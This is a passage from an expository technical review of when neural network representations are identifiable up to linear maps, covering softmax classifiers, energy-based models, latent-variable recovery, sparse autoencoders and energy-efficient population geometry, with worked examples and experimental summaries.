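Any model that computes its probabilities by a softmax over dot products belongs to the family the theorem covers. Roeder and colleagues list ordinary classifiers, the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to pick out the true continuation of an input from a set of distractors. Word2vec, a method for representing words as vectors, falls outside the family because it applies a further nonlinearity to the score.

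They compared pairs of networks using canonical correlation analysis to see how close real training comes to the ideal case. This method finds weighted sums of one network's units that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. The average correlation is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the two representations.

Roeder and colleagues designed their first experiment to meet all the conditions. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, divided them radially into 18 classes and added 20 input dimensions of noise. The networks had a two-dimensional bottleneck, so only three classes were required. To ensure that a perfect solution existed, they first trained one network on these classes and then used its outputs as the true labels for two new networks of the same design. The average correlation between the new networks reached its maximum after about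 4,000 training steps, and their representations were then almost linearly related.

The next experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the network had to recognise the matching patch from the bottom half among patches from other images. The representation had 64 dimensions. The linear similarity between independently trained networks rose during training, and it was higher with more data and with more hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. This would be expected if larger networks with more data came closer to the shared optimum, though the theorem does not specify how fast they should approach it.

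Finally, Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each model they took the last hidden layer and three earlier ones, reduced the activities to between 16 and 768 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and averaged the correlations over all pairs of models. The last layers were much more similar than the earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem but is a loose test of it, because the four models differ in width and don't assign the same probabilities to text. Keeping only the directions of greatest variance can also affect the comparison, since an invertible linear map can change which directions those are.

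### Only the layer that is read out

The theorem applies to GPT-2's last layer but not to its earlier ones, because the label vectors multiply only the last layer's activities, which makes the log-odds linear in those activities. An earlier layer affects the log-odds through further nonlinear steps, so we can't write them as a fixed set of weights times that layer's activities. For example, if the neurons in an earlier layer fired at the cube of their former rates and the next layer first took cube roots, every probability would stay the same, but in general no linear map would relate the old rates to the new ones. A particular architecture may be unable to compute cube roots, so its earlier layers may have less freedom than this, but the theorem does not set that limit.

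This restriction matters in self-supervised learning, where networks train on unlabelled data. Practitioners often discard the last few layers after training because the layer before them works better for other tasks, so theorems about the network's final output concern layers they no longer use. Partly for this reason, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks that consist of an encoder and a linear readout, so that the theorem covers the representation that practitioners keep.

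### An energy-based version

A softmax classifier models the probability of a label given an input. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a related result for models of the reverse, the probability of an input given a label or some other condition. Their models are energy-based, which means that they assign an energy to every input and treat inputs with low energy as more probable. The energy is again a dot product between features of the input and a vector for the condition:

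p(x | k) = exp(−wₖ · z(x)) / C(k)

C(k) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities of all inputs add up to 1. When we subtract an input's log-probability under condition 0 from its log-probability under condition k, C(k) and C(0) don't cancel, although the normalising terms did for the classifier. But neither constant depends on the input, so together they only add a fixed number to each equation. Solving the equations as before gives z′(x) = Az(x) + c, a linear map plus a constant.

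Khemakhem and colleagues require enough conditions for the differences between the conditions' vectors to span the feature space, which is the diversity condition again. They also require that small changes to the input move the features in as many independent directions as the dimensions permit. This second requirement prevents A from discarding more than it must and lets the theorem cover models with more features than input variables, for which A might not be invertible. If the features must be nonnegative, or if the model also uses their squares, then under further assumptions the features are determined up to reordering, rescaling and shifts.

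To test this, they trained each model from 20 random starting points on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories) and correlated the features from different runs. As a baseline, they trained energy-based models without labels. These have only one vector w, so there are no differences to build a matrix from, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Features from the models trained with labels agreed better across runs, both before and after fitting a linear map.

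Khemakhem and colleagues also tested whether this consistency is useful. They trained on eight of ten categories and fitted a simple classifier to tell apart the two unseen ones. With features from the labelled model, accuracy was 77% on images of clothing and 64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56% and 52% for the baseline. They attribute the difference to identifiability. But the labelled model had also learned to separate eight categories, which could have given it better features for separating the other two, even if those features had varied freely from run to run.

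### From another model to the true latent variables

The theorems so far compare one model with another. Reizinger and colleagues make the stronger claim that a classifier recovers the variables that generated its inputs, again up to a linear map. The proof needs little beyond the derivation above if we treat the world as one of the two models.

In their account, n latent variables s generate each input x through a fixed function, and the list s has length 1, so it is a point on a sphere. Each class k has a centre vₖ on that sphere, and the latent variables of its members cluster around the centre with a density proportional to exp(κ vₖ · s). A larger κ makes the clusters tighter. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input with latent variables s belongs to class k:

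p(k | s) = exp(κ vₖ · s) / Σⱼ exp(κ vⱼ · s)

This is a softmax classifier whose representation is s and whose label vectors are κvₖ. A trained classifier that minimises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, must match these probabilities, so it has the same log-odds as the world. If the differences between class centres span all n dimensions, its n-dimensional representation is then a linear map of s. Unlike the comparison between two networks, this argument does not need to assume that the learned label vectors are diverse, because the world's log-odds already have rank n and only diverse label vectors can match them.

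Reizinger and colleagues first proved this for DIET, which gives every training image its own label and trains the network to tell all the images apart. Ordinary classification is then the case in which many images share a label. They also show that if a DIET network scales every representation to length 1, it preserves distances and angles between latent variables, because a linear map that takes a sphere onto itself can only rotate or reflect it.

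To test the claim about classification, researchers generated latent variables, passed them through a random invertible network to produce inputs, and trained a classifier on 1,000 samples. They then measured how much of the variance in the true latent variables a linear readout could explain.

| Setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 5 latent variables, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| Same, with 10 latent variables | 97.2% |
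| Same, with 20 latent variables | 82.1% |
| Same, with 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Same, with κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Same, with Gaussian clusters | 99.6% |
| Same, with Laplace clusters | 85.4% |

The assumptions about the data hold in the first five rows, but recovery still drops to 65.5% when the clusters are tight. Tight clusters probably leave few inputs whose class is in doubt, and a network learns little about log-odds from inputs that almost certainly belong to one class. Gaussian clusters violate the stated assumptions but barely reduce recovery, perhaps because Gaussian clusters of equal width also produce log-odds that are linear in s, whereas Laplace clusters do not.

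The experiments with images are harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to classify rendered objects and then tried to decode the objects' other properties from the 512-dimensional last layer. In the Shapes 3D dataset, a linear readout predicted an object's size with a correlation of 0.21 from the pixels and 0.99 from a trained ResNet-18. In dSprites, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.92 to 0.99. However, dSprites contains only three shapes, so the classification task can determine at most two directions of the last layer, and an object's position has no bearing on its shape. The theorem therefore does not explain why position is decodable there, and the architecture or training must have preserved it.

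A similar pattern appeared with ImageNet photographs whose properties human annotators had marked. Linear readouts of two trained classifiers predicted most of these properties better than chance, but some, such as whether a picture was unusually dark or bright, could also be decoded from the pixels or from untrained networks.

Zhou and Klindt proved a more general theorem, which needs neither a sphere nor clusters of a particular shape. It assumes only that the label probabilities are a softmax of W\*s for some matrix W\*. Adding the same row to every row of W\* would not change the probabilities, so they first subtract the average row. The rank of what remains is the effective dimension n′, the number of independent directions among the latent variables on which the labels depend. If the network has at least n′ neurons, every representation that minimises the loss has the form

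z = As + ν(s)

where A has rank n′, WA = W\*, and ν(s) lies in the null space of the readout (once we have subtracted the average label vector from W as well). The part that the readout uses is linear in the latent variables. The rest, ν(s), can be any continuous function of them.

The proof splits cross-entropy into an unavoidable part, due to the randomness of the labels, and a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. With n′ or more neurons, some network can reduce the second part to zero, because W\* factors into a readout and a matrix with n′ rows, which the encoder can apply to s. Every optimal network must then also reduce it to zero, so its log-odds equal the true ones. Solving for z shows that it equals As in the directions that the label vectors can distinguish, but does not determine its components in the other directions.

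Suppose three latent variables describe a photograph: the animal's ear length, its snout length and the lighting. If the log-odds of cat, dog and bird depend in different ways on ear and snout length, then n′ is 2. A layer of five neurons has a two-dimensional part from which ear and snout length are linearly decodable, and the other three dimensions may contain the lighting, its square or nothing. If the labels depended only on the sum of ear and snout length, n′ would be 1 and the network would have to represent only that sum.

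Zhou and Klindt checked the linear part in simulations with as many neurons as effective dimensions. They drew latent variables either from a sphere or from nonnegative exponential distributions, and trained networks with and without requiring activity to be nonnegative. In all four combinations, each run from ten random starting points, a linear map from the representation recovered the latent variables almost perfectly.

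### What recovery of the latent variables depends on

Both theorems assume that different values of the latent variables s always produce different inputs x, because otherwise the network cannot work out s from x. If a sofa hides the back half of a cat, a photograph does not show how long the cat's tail is, and the best classifier has to average the label probabilities over all the tail lengths that fit the picture. An average of softmax functions is generally not a softmax of a linear function of the latent variables. Reizinger and colleagues raise a separate difficulty with periodic variables. An object's orientation returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a network may have to represent it along a curve. They left periodic variables out of their tests with rendered objects.

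The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of log-linear labels. The true log-odds are always linear functions of an optimal classifier's last-layer activities, but the latent variables can be linearly decoded from those activities only if the log-odds are linear in the latent variables too. Suppose that the log-odds of dog against cat rise with the cube of the animal's size. A one-neuron network that gives the right probabilities then has an activity proportional to the cube, so size itself is not linearly decodable. The theorem would still hold if we called the cube the latent variable. A classifier thus recovers whichever description of the world makes the labels log-linear, and whether a biologist or a rendering program would use the same description is an empirical question.

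In one setting, Zhou and Klindt derive log-linearity from more basic assumptions. They assume that classes are equally common and that, within each class, the latent variables are independent, nonnegative and exponentially distributed, with rates whose product is the same for every class. If the products or the class frequencies differ, each label's score gains a constant, which an affine readout can absorb. In their simulations, linear recovery still worked when these assumptions were moderately violated. In their other setting, where the latent variables cause the labels, they assume log-linearity instead of deriving it.

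A global optimum must also exist, and training must find it. A log-linear rule gives every label some probability for every input, so even a clear photograph of a cat gets some probability of the label "bird". Real datasets usually give each image one label and treat it as certain. A network that classifies all the training images correctly can then always reduce its loss further by scaling up its label vectors, so it never reaches a minimum. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even with arbitrarily small loss on such data, two classifiers can have representations that are far from linearly related.

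Finally, the loss in these theorems is an average over every input the world could produce. A finite dataset contains only some of these inputs, and it usually gives one sampled label for each, while the theorems require a probability for every label. This gap is especially wide for language models, because most long passages in a text corpus occur only once, with one next token. The model has to infer the probabilities of some 50,000 possible tokens from similar passages. Two models trained on the same text may infer different probabilities, and then their last layers need not be linear maps of each other.

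## How the number of dimensions changes the answer

Zhou and Klindt's theorem on linear recovery applies only to layers with at least n′ neurons. Here n′ is the rank of the centred matrix W\*, which is the number of independent directions among the latent variables that affect the labels. This effective dimension is at most n, the number of latent variables, and is always smaller than the number of labels.

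For a classifier with ten categories, n′ is therefore at most 9, far below the width of an ordinary last layer. A language model has so many tokens that n′ could be many times its width. We can only give upper limits because nobody knows the true log-odds behind a real dataset.

### Enough neurons

If m is larger than n′, the loss determines only the linear part of z = As + ν(s), and ν(s) can vary in at most m − n′ dimensions, sometimes fewer. Suppose four kinds of animal differ only in ear length and snout length, so that n′ is 2, and the layer has three neurons. Two different networks can reach the same minimal loss. In one, the readout ignores one direction of activity, so the network can represent the lighting, or anything else, along that direction. In the other, the four label vectors differ in all three dimensions, so ν(s) can't vary and the activity has to stay in a plane, because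 any movement out of it would change the log-odds.

If m equals n′, the leftover is always zero, by the same rank argument that fixed Z when r = m. Since WA = W\*, W must have rank n′. It has only n′ columns, so it maps no nonzero vector to zero. If n′ also equals n, then A is invertible and every latent variable is linearly decodable. If n is larger, the network keeps n′ weighted sums of the latent variables.

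### Too few neurons

If the number of neurons m is less than n′, no network can give the right probabilities for every input, because its log-odds vary in at most m dimensions and the true log-odds vary in n′. Zhou and Klindt prove that the encoder that best approximates these probabilities is then generically a nonlinear function of the latent variables.

Suppose a network represents each photograph with a single neuron and labels it cat, dog or bird. The two latent variables are the log-odds of cat and of dog, each against bird, so n′ is 2. The readout weights are 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for bird. For each photograph, the loss is lowest when the average readout weight is the same under the network's probabilities as under the true ones. Here that average is the probability of cat minus the probability of dog.

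| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of cat and of dog | 0, −2 | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |
| True probability of cat | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| True probability of dog | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Best activity | 0.65 | 1.28 | 1.51 |

Both latent variables rise by 2 from each photo to the next. A linear encoder's activity would change in equal steps, but the best activity rises by 0.63 and then by 0.23.

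The proof turns this into a contradiction. Suppose the best encoder were linear, z = As. Because it has fewer than n′ neurons, A ignores some direction among the latent variables. If we start from any input and move along that direction, the activity stays constant, and so do the network's probabilities and the average label vector under them. The average under the true probabilities must match this constant at every point, or a small change of activity around that point would lower the loss. But each label's true probability is proportional to an exponential that grows or shrinks at its own rate along the line. Exponentials with different rates cannot cancel over a whole interval unless all their coefficients are zero, and this happens only if all the label vectors are equal. Such a network would give every label the same probability for every input, and even a slight linear dependence on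 the latent variables, in the right direction, would improve on that. (Zhou and Klindt start from an input that evokes zero activity, which costs them an extra assumption, but any starting point will do.)

The word "generically" excludes cases in which some of the exponentials share a rate. Zhou and Klindt list labels with identical rows in W\*, which are always equally probable, and encoders whose ignored directions make no difference to any label. The argument also fails in less extreme cases. Suppose four labels each combine an animal (cat or dog) with a setting (indoors or outdoors), and the animal and the setting are unrelated, each with its own latent variable. The proof cannot rule out an encoder with a single neuron that carries only the animal variable. This encoder is linear, and it meets the matching condition at every input because the setting has no effect on the average label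 vector.

The theorem also assumes that the latent variables fill a region of their space, so that they can vary a little in every direction. This assumption fails if the latent variables lie on a sphere or if only a few of them are active at a time.

To look for the change at m = n′, Zhou and Klindt simulated eight latent variables and 64 labels, with an n′ of 8, and trained encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 output neurons on the true label probabilities. Some encoders were a single linear map, and others had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Both received the latent variables themselves as input, so they did not have to recover them from images. With two, four or six neurons, the deeper encoder matched the true probabilities better than the linear one, by a margin that shrank as m approached 8. With eight or ten neurons, both matched them almost perfectly. The pattern was the same for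 exponential, Gaussian and spherical latent variables, although the theorem does not cover the spherical ones. The deeper encoder's better match at small m shows that the linear encoder is not the best there, but it doesn't measure how far from linear the deeper one is, and a mildly nonlinear encoder could still support good linear decoding.

Zhou and Klindt call this result non-identifiability, but it concerns recovering the latent variables, not agreement between models. If two narrow networks of equal width give the same probabilities and satisfy the diversity condition, the theorem of Roeder and colleagues still applies, so their last layers are linear maps of each other and share the same distortion. Networks of equal width that satisfy the diversity condition can differ by more than a linear map only if several different approximations to the true probabilities are equally good.

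### More latent variables than readable dimensions

A layer can have enough neurons for its labels and still have fewer dimensions than there are latent variables. This can happen if the labels depend on the n latent variables s only through n′ weighted sums, A\*s, where A\* is an n′ × n matrix. An optimal network then represents these sums up to an invertible linear map, but when n′ is smaller than n, many different values of s give the same sums.

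Sparsity can settle which of these values is the true one. The latent variables are k-sparse if at most k of them differ from zero for any input. This is enough if the spark of A\*, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is above 2k. If two different k-sparse lists gave the same sums, A\* would map their difference to zero. The difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of 2k or fewer columns would be dependent, which contradicts the condition on the spark. Any n′ + 1 columns of length n′ are dependent, so the spark is at most n′ + 1, and k can be at most half of n′. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) states that almost every matrix meets the condition up to that limit, although checking it for a given matrix is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

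We can add an odour to the original recording of light and tone. Each column of this matrix gives the two neurons' responses to one signal of unit strength:

| | Light | Tone | Odour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No column is a multiple of another, but the odour column is the sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. That is enough for k = 1, which requires a spark above 2, but not for k = 2, which requires a spark above 4. If only one signal is ever present, the activities (5, 5) can only come from an odour of strength 5. If two may be present, they could also come from a light and a tone of strength 5 each. Requiring nonnegative strengths doesn't remove the ambiguity, because (3, 5) could come from a light of 3 and a tone of 5, or from an odour of 3 and a tone of 2.

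Even when only one signal is present at a time, no linear readout can pick out the light. The only weights that give 1 for the light and 0 for the tone are (1, 0), and these also give 1 for the odour. A nonlinear decoder can identify the light, because the activity determines whether the light is on.

Zhou and Klindt prove that this kind of recoverability carries over from the labels to a trained classifier. They assume at least n′ neurons, k-sparse latent variables and a spark of A\* above 2k. Projecting the activity onto the directions that the readout uses removes ν(s) and leaves As. If As is zero, then WAs = W\*s is also zero, and so is A\*s, because the labels distinguish all n′ sums. So A\* maps to zero every list that A does. The two matrices have equal rank, so their null spaces have equal dimension and are therefore the same. The spark depends only on the null space, so A has the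 same spark as A\*, and s is the only k-sparse list that A maps to the projected activity.

This covers only latent variables that the labels depend on. If the labels did not depend on the lighting, for instance, A\* would have a column of zeros and so a spark of 1.

A unique solution can still be hard to find, because the number of possible sets of active variables grows very quickly. Basis pursuit avoids this search by choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. It always finds the k-sparse solution if the matrix has the null space property, which means that in every nonzero list the matrix maps to zero, the absolute values of any k entries add up to less than those of the rest. In the example, every such list is a multiple of (1, 1, −1). Each entry of (1, 1, −1) has absolute value 1 and the other two add up to 2, so the method works when only one signal is active. If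 the odour had a tenth of its former effect, its column would be (0.1, 0.1) and the spark would still be 3. But an odour of strength 5 would evoke (0.5, 0.5), and basis pursuit would return a light and a tone of 0.5 each, because 0.5 + 0.5 is less than 5. The null space property also depends only on the null space, so A has it whenever A\* does.

To test recovery, Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 nonnegative latent variables of which one, two or three were active at a time. The 64 labels depended on eight random weighted sums. A linear encoder with eight neurons learned to predict the label probabilities, and as its error approached zero, the null space of A came to match that of A\*. Three methods then tried to recover the latent variables from the activity:

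| Method | What it receives besides the activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute values | The map A | Nearly all variance explained, for one, two or three active variables |
| Ordinary least squares | True latent variables for 5,000 training samples | About half the variance explained |
| Dictionary learning | Nothing | Correlation of about 0.86 with one active variable, lower with two or three |

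Least squares reaches only about n′/n, here 8/16, because a linear readout of eight numbers can reconstruct only an eight-dimensional part of the 16 latent variables. The activity also contained almost all the information about the other dimensions, which the lasso could recover by using sparsity. Because the encoder was linear by design, the experiment tests the recovery step, not whether a nonlinear network would learn a linear map.

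### From sparse recovery to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to write each activity vector as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Zhou and Klindt suggest that their theorem explains why such networks find interpretable features. The theorem supports only part of this explanation, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) had already outlined in *From superposition to sparse codes*: classification makes a representation linear in the latent variables, and sparse coding then separates those variables.

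The argument applies only when the compression comes from the labels rather than from a narrow layer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis as the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) observes that the linear identifiability theorem behind the argument assumed equal numbers of latent variables and dimensions, which excludes superposition. The newer theorem allows more latent variables than neurons, but only while m is at least n′. If a layer is too narrow for what its labels depend on, as a language model's may be, the best encoder is generically nonlinear and the argument fails at its first step.

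Linearity might still hold approximately. Klindt and colleagues found that a vision transformer's response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its responses to each one alone, and ten further examples gave similar results. But being approximately additive for pairs of objects is a much weaker property than the exact linearity in the theorem.

The theorem also applies only to activity projected onto the directions that the readout uses. A sparse autoencoder usually receives the whole activity vector, including any ν(s), and has to use dictionary elements to reconstruct ν(s). If ν(s) is large or strongly curved, these elements need not correspond to latent variables. Researchers also often apply the method to intermediate layers, as O'Neill and colleagues did with layer 9 of GPT-2, and the theorem does not cover layers that no linear readout uses.

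Most importantly, the theorem recovers s for someone who knows A, while a sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from the activity alone. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which this harder problem has a unique answer:

- the true matrix has a spark above 2k;
- every code, true or learned, has at most k nonzero entries;
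- the learned dictionary has as many elements as the true one and reproduces the data exactly;
- the data contain enough sufficiently varied samples for every possible set of k active latent variables.

The learned dictionary and codes then equal the true ones up to permutation and rescaling. For k = 1, each sample is a multiple of one true column and of one learned column, so the two columns are parallel. For k = 2, the samples in which latent variables 1 and 2 are active lie in a plane. If there are enough of these samples, many must share the same two learned columns, which therefore span the same plane. The samples in which variables 1 and 3 are active determine a second plane in the same way, and the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of variable 1. Hillar and Sommer extend this argument to larger k by induction.

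If the samples are random, k + 1 samples for each possible active set are enough with probability one. For 16 latent variables, that is 32 samples when k = 1, 360 when k = 2 and 2,240 when k = 3. Zhou and Klindt used 5,000, so when k = 1 they had about 300 per latent variable, when two are enough. The dictionary was therefore unique among those that give 1-sparse codes, and the correlation of 0.86 must be due to the learning algorithm, which penalised large codes and did not limit the number of active entries. Hillar and Sommer note that the usual algorithms solve a non-convex problem, and their theorem does not guarantee that learning converges.

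At the size of real sparse autoencoders, even the sampling condition can't be met in practice. A dictionary of 4,096 elements with 40 active at a time has more than 10⁹⁶ possible active sets. These conditions are sufficient but may be far from necessary, and Garfinkle and Hillar relax several of them. Their version tolerates noise, with an error in the dictionary proportional to the noise, and requires far fewer active sets. For example, if 16 latent variables are arranged in a four-by-four grid and only whole rows or whole columns can be active together, eight active sets are enough for k = 4, though each needs many samples. The learned dictionary may also have too many elements. With 18 instead of 16, it still contains at least 14 of the true ones. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, when the number of features is unknown, the smallest set that accounts for the data is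 approximately identifiable under further conditions.

Even when the dictionary is unique, its elements may look meaningless although the codes are correct, because the network's A is A\* followed by an unknown invertible map. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with patches of natural photographs that a random matrix had compressed to half their dimension. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches produced the oriented, edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs.

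The encoder of a sparse autoencoder can also prevent recovery of the latent variables. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass, with a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. O'Neill and colleagues prove that for k of 2 or more, no such encoder can recover every k-sparse code from fewer measurements than latent variables, even when the code is unique. With a ReLU, recovery already fails for k = 1 in the odour example. A unit that outputs zero for light alone and for tone alone, at every strength, cannot have a positive weight or a positive constant, so it also outputs zero for the odour. Keeping only the largest coefficient, as TopK autoencoders do for k = 1, solves the problem in this example.

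O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with an autoencoder in simulations with 16 latent variables, three of them active, and eight measurements. When neither method was given the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes with a correlation more than 10% higher than the autoencoder's. Its advantage was larger in settings where recovery is theoretically possible, which suggests that the autoencoder failed to recover information present in the activity.

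Getting the same dictionary in every training run does not guarantee the same codes either. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders to activate different elements for the same input. The dictionary in the odour example allows this when two signals may be present. They also prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly determined, up to order and sign, if reconstruction is accurate, elements occur in varied combinations, and the elements active in any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal.

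They tested this on artificial data with 4,096 true elements in 768 dimensions. Of the elements that either of two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder used for an input, only 11% were used by both. Allowing negative coefficients, which the true codes contained, raised this overlap to 49%. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal elements did not change the overlap, but an encoder that refined its code over five steps raised it to 99.7%. With the same encoder, the overlap was 87% when the true elements were clustered in similar directions. On activity from real networks, the extra steps reduced the agreement between runs.

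## Energy costs and the geometry of the population

If decodability is the only requirement, a population can carry any activity at all in its unread directions, and it can stretch or shrink along the others as long as the readout weights undo the change. In practice none of this is free, since spikes and synapses use energy and large weights amplify noise. So suppose we look for the cheapest population that delivers the targets, and that its cost is the mean squared activity plus a penalty on the readout weights:

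cost = (1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢ|² + λ|W|²

Here zᵢ is the population's response to input i, |W|² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly the weights are penalized relative to activity.

### One target

Suppose a light is off in three of five trials, dim in one and bright in one. The target is the light's strength, which is 0 when off, 2 when dim and 4 when bright, so the mean squared target is (4 + 16)/5 = 4. Let λ = 1.

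For any given weights, the cheapest response to an input with target y is the shortest vector that gives the right output. It has no component in the null space of the readout, because such a component would add length without changing the output. All the responses therefore lie on one line, and we can write z = ay, where the vector a has one entry per neuron. The readout must turn a into 1, and the smallest weights that do so have a squared length of 1/|a|². The cost is then

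4|a|² + 1/|a|²

A large a makes the activity term large, and a small a makes the weight term large. The derivative of their sum with respect to |a|² is zero when |a|² = 1/2, where each term equals 2.

The dot product of the responses to inputs i and j is |a|²yᵢyⱼ, or yᵢyⱼ/2. It is 2 for dim with itself, 4 for dim with bright, 8 for bright with itself and 0 for everything else, so no freedom remains in the similarity matrix. But only the length of a matters for the cost, so its direction is free:

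| a | Response to dim | Response to bright | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (0.7, 0.1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (2.8, 0.4) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| (0.7, −0.1) | (1.4, −0.2) | (2.8, −0.4) | (1.4, −0.2) |

All three populations have an energy cost of 4, and rotations or reflections turn them into one another. A ban on negative activity would exclude only the last. A different λ would change only the overall scale. With λ = 16, for example, |a|² would be 2 and every entry of the similarity matrix would be four times as large.

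### Several targets

Braun and colleagues solved the same problem for two-layer linear networks with any number of targets. They use the term "minimum representation-norm solutions" for the networks that fit the targets with the least squared activity. They sum the squared activity over all inputs instead of averaging it, which again affects only the scale.

At the minimum, no small invertible map that we insert between the activities and the readout can lower the cost. This is possible only if

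WᵀW = ZZᵀ

so each neuron's squared readout weights add up to its total squared activity. A neuron that the readout ignores must be silent. The similarity matrix now follows in one line, because Q² = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)Z = ZᵀWᵀWZ = YᵀY. Q is therefore the square root of the targets' own similarity matrix. A matrix of this kind has only one square root without negative eigenvalues, and similarity matrices never have negative eigenvalues, so Q is unique. (If the network can't fit the targets exactly, Y stands for its best-fitting outputs.)

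Because of the square root, the population reflects the targets' geometry in compressed form. If two targets are uncorrelated and one has 16 times the mean square of the other, the population's mean squared activity along the corresponding directions differs by only a factor of four.

Braun and colleagues also considered a penalty on the weights of both layers, |F|² + |W|², with no direct penalty on activity. These minimum weight-norm solutions are also unique up to a rotation or reflection, but their similarity matrix, XᵀVSVᵀX, depends on the inputs as well as the targets. Here V and S again contain the input directions and strengths of the regression map.

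The difference shows in a small example where a light sensor delivers a signal of 4 when the light is on and a tone sensor delivers 1 when the tone is on. The network receives each signal once, on its own, and has to output 1 for the signal that is present and 0 for the other.

| Solution | Length of response to light | Length of response to tone | Total squared activity plus \|W\|² | \|F\|² plus \|W\|² |
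|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum representation norm | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.06 |
| Minimum weight norm | 2 | 1 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

Both networks produce the same outputs, and in each the two responses are at right angles. But when activity is not penalized, the network can use the strong light signal. An input weight of 1/2 gives a response of 2, so a readout weight of 1/2 is enough. The two solutions coincide when the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, each with a mean square of 1), because mean squared activity then equals |F|².

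Braun and colleagues compared the two solutions on the 16-item hierarchy from their elephant experiment. With the minimum representation norm, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar representations. With the minimum weight norm, the similarity matrix mixed the hierarchy with chance similarities between the random input vectors. In both cases, the activity of individual units looked arbitrary. Two economical networks can therefore compute the same function but have different similarity matrices, depending on which norm each minimizes.

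### Noise in the weights

Noise in the weights favours particular geometries, although noise in the inputs did not. Suppose every weight in a two-layer linear network fluctuates independently around its proper value. Errors in the input weights pass through the readout, so the output error they cause grows with |W|². Errors in the readout multiply the hidden activity, so the output error they cause grows with the total squared activity. The product of the two kinds of error adds the same amount for all solutions of a given width.

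Braun and colleagues proved that, for suitably scaled noise, the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the total squared activity plus |W|². The minimum representation-norm solutions are defined as those that minimize this cost, so only they are the most robust to the noise. Other noise levels change the relative weight of the two terms, which rescales the similarity matrix without changing its pattern.

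We can now rank the two light-and-tone networks that were equally robust to input noise by their sum of squared activity and squared weights, where lower is better. The sum is about 100 for the network with responses (5, 0) and (0, 5), and about 320 for the one with responses (8, 4) and (2, 6). The smallest possible value for that task is 4.9, so both networks are far from the best under this noise.

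If the inputs are noisy too, the same solutions remain optimal as long as the inputs are whitened. Otherwise the optimum depends on the input statistics, but Braun and colleagues do not determine how.

They tested the idea on the MNIST networks and altered versions they had used for input noise. As the noise in the weights increased, test error rose faster in versions with rescaled, duplicated or unread units than in the originals. Duplication did less harm than the other two changes, because errors in two copies of a unit partly average out. Altering the input weights along directions absent from the data made no difference. The results fit the linear theory, but the tests compared trained networks only with deliberately inflated versions of themselves. It remains open whether the trained networks had the best possible geometry, or whether a single best one exists.

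### From activities to similarities

The square-root formula can fail if activity must also be nonnegative, as firing rates are, because its solution may contain negative entries. Dorrell and colleagues study this harder problem, in which the targets must be linearly decodable from nonnegative activity that uses the least energy. They present it as a simple case of the efficient coding hypothesis, the old idea that neurons encode the necessary information with as little energy as possible.

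The problem would be easier if it were convex. A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member, and a function is convex if its value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. When both the set of allowed solutions and the cost are convex, a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

The problem isn't convex in the activities and weights. Suppose neuron 1 responds to the light and neuron 2 to the tone, and in a second population these responses are swapped. Both populations work equally well. In their average, each neuron responds half to the light and half to the tone, so no readout can tell the two signals apart.

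The two populations do, however, have the same similarity matrix. Dorrell and colleagues therefore treat Q as the unknown, and the problem becomes convex if there are enough neurons. To see why, take any two populations that satisfy the requirements, with similarity matrices Q₁ and Q₂. Multiply all their activities by √½ and pool the neurons into one large population. Every dot product in the pooled population is half the first value plus half the second, so its similarity matrix is (Q₁ + Q₂)/2. It is an acceptable population as well:

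- No activity has become negative.
- If we also multiply both readouts by √½, each group of neurons contributes half of every target, and together they deliver the whole.
- The squared weights of this pooled readout are the average of the two original weight costs. The best readout for the pooled population costs at most this much, so the weight cost is convex.

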